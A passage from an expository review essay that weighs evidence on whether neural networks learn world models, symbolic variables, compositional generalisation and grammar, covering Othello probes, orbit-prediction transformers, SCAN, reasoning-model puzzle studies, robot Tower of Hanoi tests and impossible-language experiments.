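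Neel Nanda and others then found that linear probes do work if they classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. This classification suits the network because it predicts moves for both players. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that such probes succeeded even in a network with one layer. The earlier linear probes failed because they classified discs by colour. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "yours" and white is to move. That is an exclusive-or, which no single weighted sum with a threshold can compute. When a probe fails, the researcher may have chosen the wrong description of what to look for.

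In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models of different designs. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned very similar features. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes similar work on ordinary text by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who used a linear probe to read the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from the activations of the language model Llama-2. A model trained on text can therefore acquire something like a map, although this doesn't establish that it uses the map to answer questions.

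Marcus has complained that language models lack world models that they can keep up to date. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the Othello network as evidence that prediction can produce such a model, because the network's internal representation of the board changes with every move. The evidence is good for one simple game with fixed rules and an enormous supply of examples.

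Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, doubt that this shows a full understanding of the board. They argue that a network that has learned how the board works should use that knowledge in new tasks. To test this, they gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks further on small sets of labelled games. A network that used its knowledge of the board would give the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same position, and would treat different positions as different.

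A transformer previously trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different ones apart, where 1 is perfect. A transformer that started from random parameters scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the Othello training gave no advantage. In four other kinds of network, the training improved the first score but lowered the second.

The researchers also trained networks to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors, but even those with errors frequently had the same legal moves as the real board. A network trained to predict moves seems to learn as much of the board as that task requires.

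This is compatible with the results from probes and interventions. Li and colleagues showed that the network's representation of the board affects which moves it chooses. But Vafa and colleagues showed that further training on a new task need not build on that representation, perhaps because gradient descent finds an easier way to fit a few labelled games. A person who knows Othello would do the new task by looking at the board, so this is a weakness in how these networks transfer what they learn.

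### Symbols in text and objects in video

Researchers have also used interventions to find mechanisms in language models that resemble the variables critics say are missing. In 2025, Yukang Yang and colleagues studied how language models continue patterns of meaningless tokens, like the "ga na ga" sentences that Marcus played to infants. After a few examples of the form A B A, a model receives two new tokens and has to repeat the first one.

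The researchers found that attention heads, the separate units that perform attention within each layer, have different functions in different layers. Heads in the early layers mark each token by its role in the pattern, as the A or the B, largely regardless of which token it is. Those in the middle layers use the earlier examples to predict the role that comes next, and those in the later layers look up the token that currently has that role and output it. When the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another in which the same tokens had swapped roles, the model's answer changed as this account predicts.

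That is close to what Marcus asked for, since it keeps a variable separate from its value and applies the same operation to any value. Gradient descent produced it without a designer specifying it, though in models trained on vast amounts of text written by people who use symbols. The roles are also patterns of activation that blend into one another, unlike the entries of a conventional program. Griffiths and colleagues expect today's networks to fall somewhere between implementing symbols and doing without them. They also compare attention to how a conventional computer looks up an address in memory, and this similarity may explain why transformers acquire such mechanisms fairly readily.

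Models trained on video provide another kind of evidence. Developmental psychologists test what infants know about objects by showing them impossible events, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and measuring how long they stare. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues adapted this method for V-JEPA, Meta's network that predicts abstract representations of video instead of pixels. They showed it pairs of possible and impossible clips, and counted it as correct when its prediction error was higher on the impossible one. It was correct on 98% of the pairs in one standard set, although it had trained only on ordinary, unlabeled videos. Networks that predicted pixels and language models that accept video both did little better than chance.

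Lake and his colleagues had listed this knowledge of objects among the things people have from infancy, and here prediction was enough to produce some of it. But V-JEPA scored only 62% and 66% on two harder sets of clips, where guessing gives 50%, and it had particular trouble with collisions. The method also tests only whether events match a network's predictions. A network could predict that objects persist without being able to work out what would happen if someone removed the shelf beneath them.

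### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Planetary motion makes it possible to separate prediction from knowledge of causes. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers cases that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as what would happen if something knocked a planet off course.

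Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict forces, to test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. Its force predictions for our own solar system were poor even after it had seen 1% of the true values. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 other systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described its predictions. Searches on five samples of solar systems produced five different nonsensical laws, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search found Newton's law in the output of a comparison model.

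The comparison was uneven because the other model received the masses directly. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, so the transformer had little chance of inferring the planet's mass from positions. That may explain some of the failure. But three of the five formulas didn't contain the distance, which the transformer could have calculated from the positions in its input.

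Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the trouble to ordinary design choices. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals are as unrelated as any other two, so the network has to learn from scratch which places are near each other. Liu and colleagues examined the original network and found that it had done this only roughly. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. In a simpler experiment, they measured how the error in the learned map depends on the number of training tokens, D, and the number of intervals, V:

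error proportional to V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of intervals makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to compensate.

They tried giving the network the coordinates as plain numbers instead of tokens. When the network predicted many steps in a row, each small error fed into the next prediction, and the predicted planet soon fell into the sun or flew off into space, a problem Vafa's team had also run into. Adding a little random noise to the positions during training fixed this, because the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. Its predictions then became more accurate than with tokens.

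The improved network still hadn't discovered forces. When it was given the last 100 positions, linear probes found the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. It had apparently learned to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler would have done. When Liu and colleagues gave it only the last two positions, the result was reversed, and the probes found the force almost perfectly.

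It is easy to see why. Over a short time step, Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. In the units of this simulation, a planet at distance 1 accelerates towards the sun at a rate of 1, so the pull moves it by 0.04 in a time step of 0.2. The formula needs the force but only two positions, which are too few to fit an ellipse reliably.

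This follow-up used a simpler set-up, so it isn't an exact replication. Every orbit had the same sun and the same time step, so the force depended only on the planet's present position, which was in the input. The evidence also comes only from probes. Unlike Li and colleagues, who altered the represented Othello board, the researchers didn't alter the represented force to see whether the predicted path changed. They chose a window of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two, just as Bai and colleagues already knew how to multiply.

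The original failure was therefore not a limit in principle. But the network with the long window predicted orbits better than the one that had learned forces, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training favors the method that predicts best, which is fitting an ellipse when orbits are undisturbed. The two methods would give different predictions if something struck the planet, because its old positions would lie on the wrong ellipse. In Pearl's terms, their predictions agree under observation but differ under intervention. Including some disturbed orbits in the training data might make the network learn forces without restricting its window, although neither team tested this.

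### Two networks that draw the same skull

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues think the internal structure of trained networks may be poor even when their output is excellent. In 2025 they compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture.

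One of the pictures was a skull. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or close one of its eyes and leave it recognisable. Similar changes to the trained network mostly distorted the whole image, although the two networks' original outputs were practically identical. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it stores one fact, such as the symmetry of the face, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others. They hypothesise that large networks have the same fault, and that it makes them worse at creating new things and at continuing to learn.

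The comparison shows that behaviour doesn't reveal structure, but it is weak evidence about large models. Representing the mouth separately from the rest of the skull doesn't help a network reproduce one fixed picture, but it can help a network that learns from millions of faces, some with open mouths and some with closed ones. The Picbreeder networks also developed through a series of changes that visitors selected, so the ones that survived were those in which small changes produced something worth keeping, whereas gradient descent was given only the final picture. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to train networks by gradient descent on comparable variety and see whether the fractures remained.

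## Combining familiar parts in new ways

Researchers can test Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim about systematicity by training a network on some combinations of familiar parts and then giving it others. A network that handles the new combinations correctly shows compositional generalisation. Early results supported the critics of neural networks, and later results depended heavily on how researchers trained the network and what they counted as success.

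### Learning to jump

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced a test called SCAN, in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. A small grammar with 13 words produces 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the recurrent networks that then dominated machine translation.

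Trained on 80% of the commands, chosen at random, the best network got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. Training on only 4% of the commands, about 840, still gave about 93%. These networks could handle thousands of combinations they had never seen, as long as similar ones had appeared in training.

The networks did much worse on longer sequences. After training on every command that takes up to 22 actions, the best network correctly carried out 20.8% of those that take 24 to 48. Preventing it from stopping too early raised this to 60.2%, so stopping too early was only part of the problem.

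In the test closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, the training data contained "jump" only by itself, but "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations. Anyone who understands "walk twice" and "jump" also understands "jump twice", yet the best network got only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. When Lake and Baroni held out combinations of "turn left" instead, the best score was 90.3%. The difference is that "walk left" also produces a left turn, so training had included that action in many contexts, whereas it had included JUMP only on its own. Marcus's copying network had a similar problem with an output that training had never required.

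Even the successful networks behaved oddly. One that had mastered most "turn left" commands could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Networks did better when the training data included more combinations of "jump", though a person would need none. With eight, a network got 38.3% of the other combinations right, and with 32 it got 88.4%.

One could object that the networks had drawn a reasonable conclusion, since "jump" never came before "twice" in their training data. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failure to biases of this kind in the data. Lake and Baroni anticipated the objection and replied that a learner with the rule "x twice means x x" would find the test commands much like the training commands, because "jump" is just another value of x. The disagreement is about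 inductive bias, since both generalisations fit the data.

Researchers soon improved on these scores. The 2019 network, which kept the order of words separate from their meanings, did substantially better than other recurrent networks. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes convolutional networks that also generalised better but made unsystematic errors, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) questions the test itself, arguing that a network could do well on SCAN without generalising strongly.

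### Practising on invented languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) changed the training rather than the network. They trained an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own invented language. In each episode, the network receives 14 instructions with their translations and must translate 10 others. "Dax" might mean a red circle in one episode and "repeat three times" in another.

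The meaning of "dax" changes with each episode, so storing it in the network's parameters would be useless. The network can reduce its loss only by learning to work out meanings from the examples in its input and combine them. Its parameters stay fixed during the test, so it has to learn the new language from the examples alone.

Lake and Baroni gave people and the network the same new language. In one version, "dax", "wif" and "lug" mean red, green and blue. "Blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", "blicket" applies first and gives green, red, green. "Kiki" then moves blue to the front, so the whole phrase means blue, green, red, green.

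The 25 participants answered correctly 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. When the correct answer was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. An identical transformer trained in the usual way on the 14 examples got every new instruction wrong in all ten attempts.

The network's overall score is close to people's by design, so the match is less impressive than it looks. In a fifth of the training questions, Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answer with one produced by imitating typical human mistakes, and they chose that proportion to match people's accuracy. The 82.4% comes from sampling the network's answers according to their probabilities. When the best of ten trained networks always gave its most probable answer, it got everything right. The study is still good evidence that a standard network can learn to combine new words.

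Lake and Baroni also used the method on SCAN, this time with the correct answers throughout.

| SCAN test | Best recurrent network, 2017 | Transformer with meta-learning, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Commands chosen at random | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| New word, "jump" | 1.2% | 99.78% |
| Longer sequences of actions | 20.8% | 0% |

With ordinary training, the same transformer got less than 1% of the "jump" commands right, so the improvement came from the change in training. In each episode, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of words such as "jump", "walk" and "left". The network therefore saw "jump twice" many times with various meanings, and saw the action JUMP in every kind of sequence. In the test, one of the input examples showed that "jump" now meant JUMP.

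The shuffling removes the peculiarity of the data that had made earlier networks fail. It requires little knowledge of the grammar, but somebody has to know which words are interchangeable. Lake and Baroni accept that their method works only when a new episode resembles the training episodes. Shuffling words doesn't produce longer commands, and the network got every command in the length test wrong. It also got everything wrong on three types of new sentence structure in COGS, a test of translating English sentences into logical formulas.

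### How consistent a learner has to be

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) deny in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that this network is systematic in the way people are. They first compared the training languages with the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check progress. If the names of words and colours are ignored, 179 of the 200 used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training. The network might therefore have memorised patterns of rules and only filled in the names. This is a fair criticism of those 200 languages, but it doesn't apply to the language that people learned, because Lake and Baroni had made sure that no training language matched it, even with the words and colours renamed.

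Woydt and colleagues then ran the trained network ten times on each question. In its three worst languages, it got 41%, 52% and 54% right. In the worst one, it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice". The only example with "twice" also contained "thrice", but several other examples made the meaning of "thrice" clear, so a careful reader could have told them apart.

The two teams have different standards for success. Lake and Baroni count the network as a success if it combines new words about as well as people do and makes similar mistakes. Woydt and colleagues allow mistakes that follow from a wrong assumption, such as grouping the words of an ambiguous command differently, but only if the learner applies the assumption consistently. They also want researchers either to inspect a network's internal representations or to test it thoroughly on cases unlike its training data.

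It isn't clear that people meet the stricter standard. Lake and Baroni describe two regular patterns in people's mistakes: translating each word as a single colour, and keeping the colours in the order of the words. More than half of the mistakes fit neither pattern. Some of these may follow other rules, and others may be lapses of attention. Woydt and colleagues do show that the network hasn't acquired a procedure that works for every language of the kind it practised on. That is a weakness of this small network, and we can infer little from it about larger ones.

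Large language models provide more favourable evidence. They get similar practice from ordinary text, which constantly introduces new names and terms and then uses them in new sentences. The attention heads that continue A B A patterns show that these models can apply a rule to unfamiliar tokens. But in 2023, Lake and Baroni's preliminary experiments with GPT-4 suggested that systematicity was still a challenge, or at least an open question. Woydt and colleagues accept that training can produce internal circuits that act like symbolic rules. They mainly criticise the 2023 network for answering in one go, without checking its guess about a rule against the examples. They consider reinforcement learning for models that write out their reasoning an important step towards fixing this.

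### Towers, checkers and boats

Soon afterwards, researchers at Apple published a widely discussed study of such reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase while the rules stayed the same:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
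- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row change places by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. On small puzzles, versions that answered without a long chain of thought did at least as well as reasoning models. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on large ones accuracy fell to zero for both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but models began to fail with eight, which takes 255.

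As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. They failed at the same point even when given the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

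Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment for the models' failures. (By Lawsen's own account, Claude Opus did most of the writing.) This is clearly right for some of the results. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models down for not solving impossible puzzles. But this doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. It usually made a wrong move after about four correct ones.

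Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for n discs takes 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens, or 2,550 for eight discs, 40,950 for 12 and 81,910 for 13. The token limit therefore rules out 13 discs but can't explain failures at eight or nine, as Lawsen admitted. For those, he suggested that models stop before they reach the limit. In a replication posted by the Twitter user scaling01, a model's output described the pattern of moves and then broke off, with a note that this was to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early explains some unfinished answers, but not wrong moves in the middle of a list.

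Lawsen then asked several models, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs. Most of the programs were correct, although he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. The models could therefore state the procedure, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks.

A model's success rate can collapse suddenly without the model losing an ability. Suppose it gets each move right 99.5% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will complete the puzzle with five discs in 86% of attempts, with eight discs in 28% and with ten discs in fewer than 1%. A small, constant error rate would look like a collapse because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. However, it wouldn't explain all the results. With ten discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake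 after more than 100 moves, but with 12 discs it made one before the 50th. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both. The model seems to have made more errors per move when the task was longer.

Shojaee and colleagues report no human scores on the puzzles, so the study can't show that the models did worse than people. The ten-disc puzzle requires 1,023 moves, which would take a person about 85 minutes at five seconds each. Someone with real discs would see their positions after every move, and many people would probably make mistakes if they had to write out all the moves without seeing the discs. But a person could go back and correct mistakes, and could keep a drawing of the pegs. A fair comparison would give people and models the same means of keeping track of the discs.

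### A robot with a tower of blocks

In *The Price Is Not Right* (2026), Duggan, Lorang and colleagues tested neural and neurosymbolic systems at Tufts University on a robot version of the Tower of Hanoi, in which a simulated arm moved blocks between three areas on a table. The neurosymbolic system completed the three-block puzzle 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the better of the two neural systems. With four blocks, which none of the systems had practised, the neurosymbolic system succeeded 78% of the time and the neural systems never did. Marcus thinks the study vindicates Apple's.

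Both neural systems were versions of π0, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements of the arm. The hybrid uses one network to find the blocks in the images, a conventional planning program to work out the order of the moves, and further networks to carry out each move. It learned the planner's rules from demonstrations of stacking, but people had labelled the steps in them.

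The comparison was unequal, with advantages on both sides. The neural systems trained on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete solutions of the three-block puzzle, while the hybrid trained on 50 demonstrations of stacking and none of the puzzle being solved. But the hybrid had a ready-made planner, a separate detector for blocks, and the human labels. It also received the goal as a description of the final arrangement, whereas the better neural system received only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi".

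The three-block result mostly reflects how reliably each system moved the arm. Duggan and colleagues gave the weaker neural system a perfect plan, one step at a time, and it still never completed the puzzle. It picked up and placed blocks successfully in only 59.6% of single moves, compared with 87% for the better neural system and 99% for the hybrid. Three blocks take seven moves, so if each move succeeded independently, the better neural system would complete the puzzle about 38% of the time (0.87⁷) and the hybrid about 93% (0.99⁷). Their actual rates were 34% and 95%. The match is only rough, since the neural system's failures tended to come early in the puzzle, but better planning isn't needed to explain the difference.

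The four-block result is more informative about generalisation. Both neural systems began with the first move of the three-block solution, which was wrong for four blocks. The system with a perfect plan made this mistake even though its instruction named the right place. It had apparently learned to repeat a sequence of movements and relied too little on the instruction. This is a failure to recombine familiar actions, but it occurred in one model trained on one narrow set of demonstrations.

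The study also tested planning separately by giving three models pictures of the start and the goal, together with the rules, and asking them to write out the moves. GPT-5 produced the best possible plan in 84% of 50 attempts and an invalid one in the rest, while two much smaller models never produced a valid plan. Duggan and colleagues conclude that such models are unreliable planners, which is fair for a robot that must not make mistakes. But GPT-5 usually planned the moves correctly without a symbolic planner, so the 34% doesn't measure what neural networks can plan. In *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a robot completed the Tower of Hanoi in several trials using pretrained models to plan, though it also kept an explicit record of where the objects were.

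*NS-VLA* (2026) reports a more even comparison. Its system divides an instruction into a sequence of simple steps, keeps track of the current one, and passes it to a neural model whose design stays the same. On a real robot arm, the success rate rose from 40% to 60%, with 100 trials for each system. The improved system also had extra training on its own successful attempts, so the symbolic plan may not account for all of the gain. The result still supports adding structure to make robots more reliable, but the gain is much smaller than the Tufts figures suggest.

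### Missing ability, unreliable use or too little space

If a model lacked an ability altogether, it should fail even on short problems. The networks that couldn't "jump twice" did, but the same kind of transformer learned to do it when trained differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure at River Crossing with three pairs is harder to explain by a lack of space or an occasional slip, because the solution takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few examples of such puzzles during training. If so, it had learned to solve familiar puzzles better than it had learned to search for solutions to new ones.

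The Tower of Hanoi results suggest that the models had the relevant ability but used it unreliably. They could state the procedure and carry out dozens of steps correctly, but they went wrong well before they ran out of tokens. They may also have used their tokens badly. According to Lawsen, they usually listed the moves without recording the discs' positions after each one, so they had to reconstruct the positions from everything they had written before. If recording the positions took another 20 tokens per move, an eight-disc solution would need about 7,700 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000. The token limit is enough to explain the failures only from about 13 discs.

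The models in the puzzle and planning experiments are also old. The most recent is GPT-5, from 2025, so we don't know from these experiments how newer models would do on the same puzzles. The closest evidence is Mohsenvand's multiplication test, in which three newer models got every product right. This is evidence that models have become more reliable at long procedures, but it is weaker evidence that they can now find unfamiliar ones, because multiplication is more familiar than River Crossing.

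## Learning language, and learning from few examples

The strongest psychological argument for a limit is about grammar. In the 1960s Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences children hear contain too little information to determine the grammar they end up with, so part of it must be inborn. If he was right, a learner without that inborn part should fail to learn the grammar from the same sentences, however good it is at finding patterns.

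### The poverty of the stimulus

English speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child who hears this could conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" in the sentence, or to move the "is" of the main clause. The rules give different results only for sentences such as "The dog that is barking is hungry", where moving the first "is" gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 0.1% of the sentences adults say to children distinguish the rules, and reports 0.22% in its own material. Yet children consistently use the main-clause rule by the age of about four and a half. Chomsky explains this by proposing that they never consider the first-"is" rule.

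A child can still hear a rare kind of sentence many times. Ten million words, in sentences of about five words, make two million sentences, and 0.05% of those is 1,000. Children may also get indirect evidence from the many other sentences that show how words group into phrases. The argument therefore depends on how much a general learner could learn from such evidence.

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved a theorem that seemed to settle this. His learner receives grammatical sentences one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every sentence of the language, and guesses a grammar after each one. It succeeds if at some point it guesses correctly and never changes its guess afterward.

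Suppose the only word is "ha". The first language allows only the sentence "ha", the second also allows "ha ha", and so on, and a final language allows any number of repetitions. A speaker says the sentence "ha" over and over until the learner guesses the first language, then adds "ha ha" until it guesses the second, and continues this way forever. The learner keeps changing its guess, although it hears exactly the sentences of the unlimited language. It could avoid this by guessing the unlimited language early, but if the true language stops at two repetitions, no sentence will ever contradict that guess. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a collection that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

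Real verbs raise the same difficulty. English speakers say both "give a book to the library" and "give the library a book", but only "donate a book to the library". A child whose grammar also allows "donate the library a book" will never hear a sentence that rules it out, and parents rarely correct grammar.

Gold's theorem, like the no-free-lunch theorems, applies to people as well as machines. It also assumes that the sentences may come in an order designed to mislead the learner. If speakers instead produce sentences at random with stable frequencies, the absence of a sentence is evidence that the grammar forbids it. Suppose the over-general grammar allows both patterns for "donate" and makes them equally likely. If the child hears the verb 20 times, always with "to", the probability of that is about one in a million (1 in 2²⁰) under the over-general grammar and 1 under the correct one.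 In 1969 James Horning proved that a learner who weighs grammars in this way can find the right one from grammatical sentences alone, for a large class of probabilistic grammars. Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi obtained a related result in 2007 using Solomonoff's predictor. These proofs show that Gold's theorem doesn't rule out learning when sentences are random in this way, but Horning's method is impractical because it searches through an endless list of grammars.

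Yang and colleagues tested ordinary networks instead. They trained small transformers on text resembling what children hear and read, after removing every sentence that directly showed the right rule for questions or for three other constructions. They then measured how often the networks assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one. Guessing would give 50%. On questions, the networks scored 55.7% after training on 10 million words, and 51.9% after training on 100 million words with nothing removed. They did better on the rules that forbid questions such as "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", improving from 68.2% to 81.5%.

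Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn grammatical structure from indirect evidence. Their results for questions hardly support this, because a simple model that looks at only five words at a time scored 60.7% on the questions when trained on the same 10 million words. GPT-5.4, however, scored over 90% on all nine types of sentence in the test. A network can therefore learn these distinctions, but nobody has shown that it can learn them from the sentences a child hears.

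### The past tense

A famous dispute of the 1980s was about a much smaller part of grammar, the past tense. Children often say "came" correctly at first, later say "comed", and then return to "came". Psychologists had taken "comed" as a sign that the child had discovered a rule. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland reproduced the pattern with a network that learned to turn the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. The network had a single layer of trained connections and no explicit rule. They trained it first on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then on 410 more, most of them regular. It began to add "-ed" to irregular verbs it had got right before, and then recovered.

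Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long criticism in 1988. They pointed out that the temporary errors came from the sudden addition of many regular verbs, and that children's vocabularies don't change so abruptly. The network also produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail" and gave no answer for "jump". Because its input contained only sounds, it had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense, although one becomes "rang" and the other "wrung". Pinker and Prince argued that people store irregular forms in memory and have a rule that adds "-ed" to all other verbs.

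In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell returned to the problem with a recurrent network of the kind then used for translation. It learned almost all its training verbs and formed the past tense of new regular verbs correctly, without bizarre errors like "membled". Most of the faults Pinker and Prince had found therefore came from the 1986 design. But Maria Corkery and colleagues reported in 2019 that the newer network was a poor model of how people form past tenses. When they retrained it from different random parameters, how closely its answers for invented verbs matched people's varied from run to run. Even the combined results of these runs matched people's answers less closely than an older rule-based model did.

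Networks have been able to learn the past tense for years. It is still an open question whether people learn it the same way, which was the question Pinker and Prince cared about most.

### Languages that nobody speaks

In March 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull made a broader claim in the New York Times, that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility" (quoted in Bowers and Mitchell, 2025, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*). An impossible language, in this sense, breaks a principle that linguists believe all human languages follow. For example, many linguists hold that grammatical rules apply to phrases and never depend on counting words.

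In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim by altering English. In one version, they shuffled the words of every sentence at random. In another, they shuffled all sentences of the same length in the same way. In others, they reversed the sentences or moved the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural to four words after the verb. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each version and measured its perplexity on new sentences. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

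Ordinary English, or the version closest to it, always gave the lowest perplexity. Random shuffling gave the highest, while the reversed and counting versions were only slightly harder than English. Kallini and colleagues attribute these differences to information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to appear close together. Transformers trained to predict the next token seem to learn languages with this property more easily, even without a built-in grammar.

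Bowers and Mitchell reply that the hardest versions were just random, or required the network to learn a separate random order for each sentence length. Such languages would be hard for almost any learner. They also say that only two of the versions were harder than English. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), which shares two authors with the original study, answers that all of them were. Both descriptions have some basis, since the network preferred English to every version, but often by very little. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the experiment never compared counting rules with rules that depend on phrases, which is the contrast linguists care about.

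Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, extended the test to nine languages. The network learned the real language more easily in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. It usually learned languages with fully reversed sentences more easily than the originals. *Anything Goes?* (2025) had reported more human-like results in another multilingual test. The two studies split text into tokens differently and used different training settings, which may explain the disagreement. But if such details can reverse the result, a small difference in perplexity is poor evidence of a human-like bias.

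The latest results come from much larger models. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) further trained existing language models on altered English. The table shows how much higher the models' perplexity was on the altered English than on the matching unaltered version.

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 83.9% | 39.3% |
| Fixed scrambled order for each sentence length | 58.3% | 17.0% |
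| Part of each sentence reversed | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker moved four words | 32.9% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues think large models rely more on meaning and less on word order. A simpler explanation is that these models already knew English, so they only had to learn how the altered version corresponds to it, much as someone who reads English can learn to read it backwards. To test Chomsky's claim properly, researchers would have to train a large model from scratch on an impossible language.

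It isn't clear that even people meet the standard. In a 2003 experiment that Futrell and Mahowald cite, people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. The evidence for a difference came from brain scans. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes the scans as testing whether part of Broca's area, a region involved in grammar, responds to rules based on word position in the same way as it does to the rules of real languages. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that nobody knows exactly which languages are impossible.

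If language models do learn impossible languages easily, they are poor models of children. But the ability to learn languages that people can't doesn't limit what a machine can learn. It would mean the machine needs more data, because a learner that considers more grammars needs more evidence to choose among them. How much more depends on which grammars it tries first. Futrell and Mahowald suggest that human biases may also be soft preferences, some of them useful for tasks besides language, in which case networks could acquire similar ones.

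### What the text leaves out

In *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding* (The Gradient, 2021), Walid Saba argues that machine learning can't lead to language understanding. He notes that people leave out whatever they can assume a listener knows, so understanding a sentence means restoring the missing part, or "uncompressing" it. He argues that machine learning does the reverse, because learning a pattern amounts to compressing data.

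The argument confuses compressing training examples with compressing meaning into a sentence. Training compresses many examples into one set of parameters, but those parameters can contain the background knowledge that a listener uses to fill in what a single sentence leaves out. A doctor's education also condenses many cases into general knowledge, which she later uses to interpret a patient's three-word complaint.

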